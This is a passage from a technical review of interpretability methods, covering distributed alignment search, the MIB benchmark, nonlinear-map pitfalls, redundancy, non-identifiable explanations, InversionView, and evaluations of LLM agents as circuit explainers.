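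The pairs are the same for every method. Each colour question comes with nine prepared counterfactuals, each IOI sentence with eight and each sum with seven, although the variable track uses only some of them. The benchmark also has a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that never appear in the public data. A separate test set matters because the search can easily overfit. On the colour questions, DAS uses about 300 pairs to fit 16 directions in vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries. The original DAS paper's scores for hierarchical equality and BERT were measured on the training pairs.

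These results for Llama-3.1 8B are IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

| Method | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, science questions | A city's country | The carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over single units | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
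| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Swap the whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in each column, and sparse autoencoder features do no better overall than single units. DAS uses the causal model's labels to learn directions for this variable, and the masks use the same labels to select a subset of ready-made features. Both methods therefore use supervision, although *MIB* presents the result as a win for supervised features. DAS also trains on the quantity that the benchmark measures. *MIB* acknowledges that DAS's lead is unsurprising and treats its scores as an upper target for the unsupervised methods.

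The size of the lead depends on the task. On the science questions, DAS beats principal components by only two points, and by one at the best layer. The 24-point lead on colour questions may be partly due to the small dataset, since about a hundred examples are too few to estimate principal components well. Sparse autoencoders are also at a disadvantage because they don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and the benchmark leaves the unreconstructed remainder as it was in the original run. No mask can swap any part of the variable that is in that remainder.

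The position scores average three kinds of pair, in which the order, the letters, or both change. By the reasoning in the multiple-choice table, an idle site would pass only the pairs where just the letters change, and a site holding the finished letter would pass only those where just the order changes. Each would score about 33%. The whole-vector average of 46% is not far above that baseline, while 77% is well above it.

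For cities the baseline is higher. The original prompt might ask for the continent of Paris, with a counterfactual about Tokyo. Swapping only the *country* should leave the answer as Europe, while swapping everything about the city would change it to Asia. Half of the original prompts ask about the variable under test, so the answer should change, and half ask about another, so it should stay the same. Swapping a site that has no effect on the answer gives the right result for the second half, and swapping a site that holds everything about the city gives the right result for the first. Both score roughly 50%, so DAS's 58% for the country is a modest result.

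Half of the RAVEL counterfactuals are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city without asking anything. These sentences have no answer to copy, so DAS can't succeed by copying a finished answer instead of the variable. In Gemma-2 2B, DAS still found the country in the middle layers with these sentences, but its scores were generally lower than with questions.

On IOI, the benchmark revisits the finding by Wang and colleagues that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small carry both a pointer to a position and a name. The refitted causal model again gives the position more weight than the name, 2.0 against 0.8. Methods are scored by squared error in the predicted logit difference, so lower is better. DAS scored 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the name, while the best assignment of whole heads scored 2.45 and 2.82. That assignment gave the position to three heads and the name to the fourth,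 so much of the separation between the two variables was present without any learned directions.

### How carry pairs misled the search

The addition results include the clearest case of a search finding whatever scores well on its pairs. Some of *MIB*'s pairs change the carry and little else, such as 17+75 = 92 with 11+71 = 82. The label for this pair is 82, the result of 17+75 without the carry. With these pairs, DAS seemed to find the carry at the last token in Llama's middle layers.

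But the tens digit of the answer also changes from 9 to 8. A site holding that digit, or the whole answer, would turn 92 into 82 without representing a carry. When the benchmark tested the carry on randomly chosen pairs, where the answer depends less closely on the carry, *MIB* describes the result as "a total failure".

The slides' pair of 17+25 and 30+47 would have shown the difference. Swapping the carry from the second sum into the first gives 32, while swapping the tens digit gives 72 and swapping the whole answer gives 77. Keeping everything except the variable constant tied the variable to the output here, as isolating pairs did in the equality task.

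The average in the table weights the two kinds of pair equally. A site holding the tens digit would pass all the carry pairs and few of the random ones, so it would score a little above 50%. In Llama, DAS averages 54%. Its best layer reaches 65%, so there may be a weak signal of something other than the tens digit, but the evidence for a carry is weak. In Gemma, the scores are at chance.

### More flexible maps

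*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition built on *MIB*. One team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the variable track, submitting two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network during training, and the other only through a function that squashes large values. Both let the search combine features in ways that a rotation can't.

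| Variable in Llama-3.1 8B | DAS | Squashing function only | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| A city's country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| A city's language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Answer position, colour questions | 77 | no entry | 81 |
| The carry in addition | 54 | 53 | no entry |

The gains on cities are large, and the simpler extension accounts for nearly all of them. There was no gain on the carry. Arad and colleagues call for more controls before crediting these gains to the language model, because a flexible search might learn the causal variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The small network operates only during training, so this worry may apply less to the final swap than to a method that stays flexible after training.

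Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how far the problem can go. They replace the rotation with any invertible map φ. The experimenter applies φ to both activations, swaps some coordinates, and applies the inverse of φ to get back to an activation the network can use. They prove that, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task:

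- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can;
- different inputs always leave different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network's layers can be matched to the order in which the algorithm computes its variables;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because the activation still identifies the whole input. A flexible enough map can therefore determine the input, compute the variable's value and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map can convert the result into an activation that makes the later layers return the label. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

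Sutter and colleagues point out that even when such a map exists, an optimizer may not find it from limited data, so they also trained some maps. On hierarchical equality, rotations gave the familiar drop in the third layer, but nonlinear maps scored close to 100% in every layer. With an untrained network, the most complex map still scored above 80%. The hypothesis that the site holds only the first symbol stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, apparently because the maps were too small. So searches still fail sometimes, but a failure may reflect the map's limited capacity.

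For IOI, they tested an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all of the models, and the alignment was perfect before any training. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Rotations scored higher as this model got better at the task, and came close to a perfect score only when it was fully trained.

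That last comparison is the best argument for keeping the map linear, because a score that rises when the model learns the task is more likely to depend on what the model learned. It doesn't prove that networks store variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence from other work that some concepts are stored nonlinearly. Researchers who allow only rotations will miss those concepts, but if they allow every map, they will find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a point in between. The 2023 definition of a distributed swap already allowed any invertible map, and Geiger and colleagues chose rotations partly because they are easier to compute.

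### Directions that are normally inactive

A linear map can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described what they called an "interpretability illusion", in which a learned direction passes the swaps by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. An invented network with three hidden units shows the principle. It takes a number x and returns it:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = h_3 + 2h_2$$

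Only unit 3 carries x to the output. Unit 1 also holds x, but the output doesn't depend on it. Unit 2 is always zero, although the output would change if it weren't.

Suppose a researcher searches only units 1 and 2. Swapping either unit alone has no effect, but swapping along the diagonal between them changes the output. If x is −1 in the original and 1 in the counterfactual, unit 1 differs by 2 between the runs, and the diagonal swap splits this difference equally between the two units. Unit 1 goes from −1 to 0, unit 2 goes from 0 to 1, and the output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, which matches the counterfactual's output. The same calculation works for any two values of x, so this direction would get a perfect IIA on every possible set of pairs.

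Swapping the whole of units 1 and 2 exposes the problem. This has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on one unit and the other is zero in both runs. A large effect from part of a site and none from the whole site is a reason for suspicion. It isn't conclusive, because two genuine effects in a site can cancel out, as they did when Prakash and colleagues swapped the characters and objects. The partial swap also gives unit 2 a value that it never has on natural inputs, a kind of deviation that Grant and colleagues measure.

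In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The network with the 20° rotation supports the first of these arguments, because it shows that the correct direction for a variable can include a component that has no effect on the output. The network's output depends only on the sum H₁ + H₂, so it stays the same when one unit rises and the other falls by the same amount. The correct direction for x₁ includes a component of this kind, and removing it leaves a direction at 45°, which fails. With (1, 1) as the original and (1, 0) as the counterfactual, swapping along the 45° direction also changes x₂, so the output drops to −0.52 when it should stay positive.

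The two networks differ in the part of the learned direction that affects the output. In the 20° network this part is H₁ + H₂, which varies with every change of input, while in the invented network it is unit 2, which changes only when the experimenter intervenes. A researcher can check for this difference without further swaps by recording how much that part varies on ordinary inputs.

### What the controls can repair

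Testing on new pairs of the same kind shows whether a search has memorised its training examples. It wouldn't have distinguished the carry from the tens digit, because every new pair of that kind ties the two together. It also didn't rule out the nonlinear maps, whose accuracy Sutter and colleagues measured on held-out pairs.

Testing on a different kind of pair is a stronger control. For the multiple-choice question, a researcher could train the search on pairs that change only the order and test it on pairs that change both order and letters. A search that had located the finished letter would then return X instead of A. Random sums served as this kind of test for the carry, and Wikipedia sentences for cities. But a dormant direction like the one through units 1 and 2 passes the test on every kind of pair. So does a map flexible enough to compute the variable correctly from the input, because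 the algorithm it has learned also works on new kinds of pair.

Running the search on an untrained network shows how much of a score the search can produce by itself. If the untrained network reaches 100%, as it did with nonlinear maps on IOI, then 100% on the trained network isn't evidence of what that network learned. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one isn't a reliable correction, though. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after full training than before it, possibly because their activations had become harder for the map to use. The control is also little help when a trained network holds information without using it, since an untrained network may not hold that information in the same accessible form.

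Another warning sign, which is easier to check for, is IIA far above the network's ordinary accuracy. On pairs of identical inputs, the two are equal whichever invertible map the search uses, so if IIA is much higher on other pairs, the extra accuracy has to come from the search. This happened with the Pythia models that had never learned IOI. Filtering out the model's mistakes, as *MIB* does, makes this comparison impossible unless the researcher also reports the accuracy before filtering.

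Limiting the map makes the search less likely to find a variable that the model doesn't have, but it also makes a negative result harder to interpret. *MIB* suggests that carry scores may be low because the models have no carry variable or because they store it nonlinearly. A nonlinear map would support the second explanation only if it scored well on random sums and clearly worse on an untrained copy of the same model.

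## What counterfactual pairs can miss

A swap can also fail because a network stores the same variable twice. Suppose the network for the three-number sum keeps two copies of the sum of the first two numbers and uses their average. With 1+2+3 as the original and 4+5+6 as the counterfactual, swapping both copies gives the predicted 12. Swapping only one gives an average of 6 and an output of 9. This counts as a failure under IIA, even though the site holds the hypothesized variable. A site holding only the first number would also give 9, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that this is what the site holds. With 2+4+7 as the counterfactual, swapping one copy gives 7.5. No explanation in the earlier table predicts that, so the researcher would at least know that something was wrong.

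### Redundant causes

A single swap still changes that network's output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that redundancy can also hide a cause completely. In a standard philosophical example of *overdetermination*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. If only one of them hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

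A few tiny networks show when a swap can detect redundant parts. In each, every hidden unit copies the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if enough units are 1. The entries show the output after swapping one unit.

| Units needed for an output of 1 | Original 1, counterfactual 0 | Original 0, counterfactual 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 1 (no change) | 1 (changed) |
| Both of two | 0 (changed) | 0 (no change) |
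| Any two of three | 1 (no change) | 0 (no change) |

Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component's activity where it is present and adding it where it is absent. With pairs, this only requires running each pair in both orders, and it finds the units in the first two rows. It doesn't work for the third row, because the three units agree whatever inputs the researcher chooses. The researcher has to swap two units at once.

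Mueller also recommends more varied data, which helps when the redundant parts are not exact copies. Suppose that one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both make country names more likely. On questions that contain both kinds of term, swapping one neuron may have little visible effect because the other still makes country names more likely. On a purely geographical question, only the first neuron is active, so swapping it has a visible effect. Researchers can include such cases in their pairs by looking for inputs on which the suspected duplicates activate differently.

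Backup components are harder to find with pairs. Take a network with an input x of 0 or 1 and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, x - h_1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2$$

On ordinary inputs, the second unit is always 0, so copying its value from one run to another has no effect. But if x is 1 and a researcher sets the first unit to 0, the second rises to 0.5 and restores half of the output. To find the backup, the researcher has to hold the first unit at 0 and then also set the second to 0. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that take over in this way. Mueller considers backups easier to find than simultaneous causes, because researchers can disable the components they already know and look for new effects. But this works only if the backup is incomplete. If the second unit restored the whole output, swapping the first would have no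 effect either, and researchers would have no known component to disable.

Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search that adds one component at a time to the set under test. But if the search picks each component by its immediate effect, it can't get past the first step in the network that needs any two of three units.

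It's unclear how often this matters. Mueller acknowledges that nobody has yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of components usually add up, so the components can be found one at a time. But backup heads do exist, and many circuit methods discard components whose individual effects fall below a threshold. Mueller also argues that missing even a few components is a problem, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The omissions would then bias the results towards information that networks store only once.

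### Chains of cause and effect

Mueller's other argument concerns experiments that test a mechanism one link at a time. If A affects B and B affects C, it is natural to conclude that A affects C. A hiker on a mountain shows why this can be wrong. A boulder rolls towards the hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. As a small network, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", this is:

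$$\text{duck} = \text{boulder}, \qquad \text{survive} = 1 - \max(0,\, \text{boulder} - \text{duck})$$

The hiker survives with or without the boulder because the boulder acts along two paths that cancel out. Copying "duck = 0" from the run without a boulder into the run with one changes survival from 1 to 0, so survival depends on ducking. Prakash and colleagues dealt with a similar cancellation in their story experiments by freezing the drink tokens, which requires controlling several sites at once.

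Testing different links with different pairs can lead to the same false conclusion. Suppose A and Z are inputs of 0 or 1, B is the larger of A and 2Z, and the output is 1 if B is 2 and 0 otherwise. When Z is 0, changing A from 0 to 1 moves B from 0 to 1, so the link from A to B passes its test. When A is 0, changing Z from 0 to 1 moves B from 0 to 2 and changes the output, so the link from B to the output passes too. But A never affects the output. In this case, choosing better pairs is enough to catch the error. If the second link is tested with the change that A causes in B, from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0.

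Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that A affects C when A affects B and B affects C: A can bring about every value of B, and every path from A to C passes through B. The hiker network violates the second condition, and the other network violates the first. Mueller expects neurons and attention heads to rarely meet either condition, because many other components influence each one and many paths lead around it. The whole residual stream after a layer, taken at every token, can act as a bottleneck, but such a large vector is hard to interpret.

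Mueller therefore advises researchers to treat each link in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects, and to keep some components that affect later components even if they have no measurable effect on the output. For example, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025; first released in 2024) presents a circuit for how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. In that circuit, a feature at layer 3 promotes the next item in a sequence, but no links lead into that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on the feature instead of the output. The new circuit contained features for individual numbers at layer 0, for lists of numbers at layer 1 and for increasing lists at layer 2.

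The circuit also contained features for bracketed citations, which probably reflected the sample of text more than how the model counts. Keeping every local link would make a circuit too large to understand. Mueller again suggests using more varied data, so that components relevant to only a few inputs fall below the threshold, and then testing on new data that differs in controlled ways.

### Several explanations can pass every test

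Finding every component and testing every pair may still leave more than one explanation. Take a network for the three-number sum whose hidden units simply hold the three numbers:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = y, \qquad h_3 = z, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 + h_3$$

One hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers and keeps their sum at units 1 and 2. Another is that it first adds the last two and keeps their sum at units 2 and 3. Swapping units 1 and 2 gives x′ + y′ + z, as the first hypothesis predicts, and swapping units 2 and 3 gives x + y′ + z′, as the second predicts. Both hypotheses get an IIA of 100% on all one million pairs of digit triples, although the network adds all three numbers at once. A smaller swap reveals this, as in the search for separate words in BERT, because copying unit 2 alone changes only the second number.

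Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first has two hidden layers of three units each and was trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

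They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, with everything else deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they then listed the ways to label its units as logic gates that fitted the units' activations. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. The other checks whether only the first input or only the second is true. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100% in swaps, and the researchers found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to the network's units. Better pairs could hardly have narrowed these down because, apart from a little added noise, XOR has only four inputs and 16 ordered pairs.

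As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median for perfect algorithm matches rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

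These totals overstate the number of serious rivals. If one layer passes a value unchanged to the next, a variable has a perfect location in each layer, but most people wouldn't call these competing explanations. The circuit test is also lenient, because part of the network can pass if it could compute XOR by itself, even if the full network doesn't rely on that part. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss.

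*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* concludes that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, even if we prefer the simplest one. It suggests requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's activity, including activity in the parts the explanation leaves out, or to satisfy several independent criteria. It acknowledges that large language models, which learn many tasks, may behave differently, but argues that this needs to be demonstrated.

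It also discusses the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling a model's behaviour. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues made an argument of this kind when they defended DAS against the charge that it produces illusions. The reply is reasonable as long as the purpose is clear. In the three-unit network, each hypothesis correctly predicts the effect of swapping the units it names, but neither can be used to predict the effect of editing unit 2 alone.

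### Looking without a hypothesis

All these tests require someone to think of the algorithm first. Marks and colleagues argue that such methods are poorly suited to cases where researchers can't anticipate how a model produces a surprising behaviour. They start instead from the features of sparse autoencoders. They estimate how much each feature affects the output, keep the most influential ones, and then read examples of the text that activates them.

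Marks and colleagues demonstrated this on a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses. It saw only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. A person inspected the features that affected the classifier's answers and judged 55 of 67 irrelevant to profession in Pythia-70M, and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2 2B. The researchers switched off the irrelevant features and retrained the last step of the classifier on the same biased data. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 93.1% for Pythia and from 67.7% to 95.0% for Gemma, about as high as training on unbiased data. The classifier's answers matched gender about half the time, as expected by chance.

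The experiment didn't require biographies that differed only in gender, but Marks and colleagues built its data around a bias they already knew about, so it doesn't show that the method finds biases nobody suspects. Another of their experiments comes closer to discovery. They automatically grouped contexts from a large body of text by how Pythia-70M predicts the next word, then computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. One group seemed to be about continuing sequences. Its circuit combined a general mechanism for predicting the next item in a series with narrow ones that copy the 3 from an earlier "A3" when "A" appears again. Someone who had started with a single hypothesis about counting could easily have missed that combination.

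Marks and colleagues still used counterfactual pairs for grammar tasks, matching singular sentences with plural ones. For the classifier and the automatic groups, they set features to zero, which is less artificial than zeroing an ordinary neuron because most features are inactive on most inputs. The method also needs trained sparse autoencoders, and people may label the same feature differently. Circuits small enough to read can leave out a great deal. The one they examined most closely in Pythia had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

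### Which inputs look the same to the network

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, start from a single activation and ask which other inputs would produce nearly the same one. If all of these inputs have the subject "John" but differ in everything else, the activation holds the subject and little more. Write f(x) for the activation at a site on input x, and z for the activation under study. The set of interest is

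$$B = \{\,x : D(f(x),\, z) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

where D measures distance and ε is a threshold. There are far too many possible sentences to check, so Huang and colleagues train a second network, a decoder, to generate inputs from activations. They then run each generated input through the original network and keep it only if its activation really is close enough.

In one experiment, a small transformer has to count how often a target letter occurs in the string of letters before it. For an input with three g's, the inputs with similar activations after the first attention layer all had "g" as the target, but some had four g's instead of three. After the following MLP, only inputs with three g's still had similar activations, so the network had made the count more precise. In the next layer, at the token just before the answer, inputs with three c's or three m's also gave nearly the same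 activation, so the network had mostly discarded which letter it was counting.

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, and their interpretations matched Wang and colleagues' for 23 of its 26 heads. Wang and colleagues had used a series of purpose-built counterfactuals to separate the pointer and the name that the S-inhibition heads carry, while Huang and colleagues could read both directly from the generated inputs. They present this as an advantage because researchers don't have to guess what a head might carry before designing an experiment.

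Huang and colleagues found that a transformer that adds three-digit numbers usually stored the two tens digits separately. It sometimes stored just their sum, but only when the digits added up to 9. In these cases, a carry from the ones column can reach the hundreds, as in 345+257 = 602. Swapping the whole activation would have given the same answer whether the network stored the digits or their sum. InversionView could also settle the ambiguity in the three-unit network. For 1+2+3, every input with a similar activation at units 1 and 2 would begin with 1 and 2. If those units held only a sum, inputs that begin with 0 and 3 would have similar activations too.

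InversionView doesn't require the researcher to choose a pair, but they must still choose the distance measure, the threshold and the inputs for training the decoder. Huang and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the generated inputs shared a recognisable property. The method can't separate properties that always occur together in the inputs. For example, if every sentence contains two names, a pointer to the repeated name would look the same as a pointer to the other name. Reading the generated inputs for many sites is also laborious. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters.

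### One method proposes, another tests

InversionView, like a probe, can detect information that the network never uses. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes explaining a behaviour from verifying a stated hypothesis. It notes that sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts nobody proposed in advance, but calls the evidence they provide correlational. Verifying a hypothesis requires interventions, usually scored by IIA.

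Designed pairs can also reveal something unexpected if they allow enough different outputs. With lists of 20 facts, for example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues could see that the positional signal was blurred. Answers that match no prediction are evidence that the list of hypotheses is incomplete, and sometimes a clue to what is missing. Mueller's earlier paper criticizes the scores used with DAS for not indicating *how* a hypothesis is wrong. Reporting which wrong answers the patched network gives would help.

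Huang and colleagues used InversionView, the exploratory method, to hypothesize that one head in the letter-counting network collects the count at the target letter and a later head moves it to the end. They then tested this hypothesis with pairs of strings that differed in one letter. If the later head depends entirely on the earlier one, patching the later head first should have a large effect, but patching it after the earlier head should have almost no further effect. Both predictions were correct.

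Several groups are now trying to automate this cycle with language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them with targeted prompts. A second part writes sets of prompts to find new features. The paper reports better explanations than a language model gives in a single attempt.

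*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tested whether an agent benefits from designing its own pairs. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, proposed three to five hypotheses per round about a component and chose experiments to test them, including patching with prompt pairs it designed. For comparison, the same model received a fixed set of results from randomly sampled counterfactuals and had to explain the component in one attempt. Across six published circuits, the agent's explanations matched those of human researchers about as often as the one-attempt explanations did.

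The comparison is too weak to show that careful design doesn't help. When asked directly, Claude could list the components of the IOI circuit from memory, and it could guess plausible explanations for other tasks without any experiments. The published explanations are also sometimes wrong. One head in Pythia-160M was labeled a "previous-token head", but it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary passages. Many of the agent's prompts also tested whether a head behaved the same way in new sentences, which is useful but doesn't necessarily distinguish between hypotheses.

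To avoid memorised answers, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The agent observes a component, states a hypothesis and tests it, in up to three rounds. The best models assigned 79% of components to the right category and described 83% of the tasks correctly.

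The three commercial models were better at proposing hypotheses than at planning experiments to test them. Human raters scored both on a subset of 17 components. The models averaged 1.94 out of 2 for how well their hypotheses fitted the agent's observations, but scored between 1.24 and 1.71 for whether their planned experiments would test those hypotheses. In one weak plan, the hypothesis was that a component combines information from earlier tokens, but the experiment tested only whether the component mattered. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

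Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The circuit includes redundant components and some that seem to hold the answer but have little effect on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro described only one correctly, often because it treated a component whose activity correlated with the answer as one that helped produce it.
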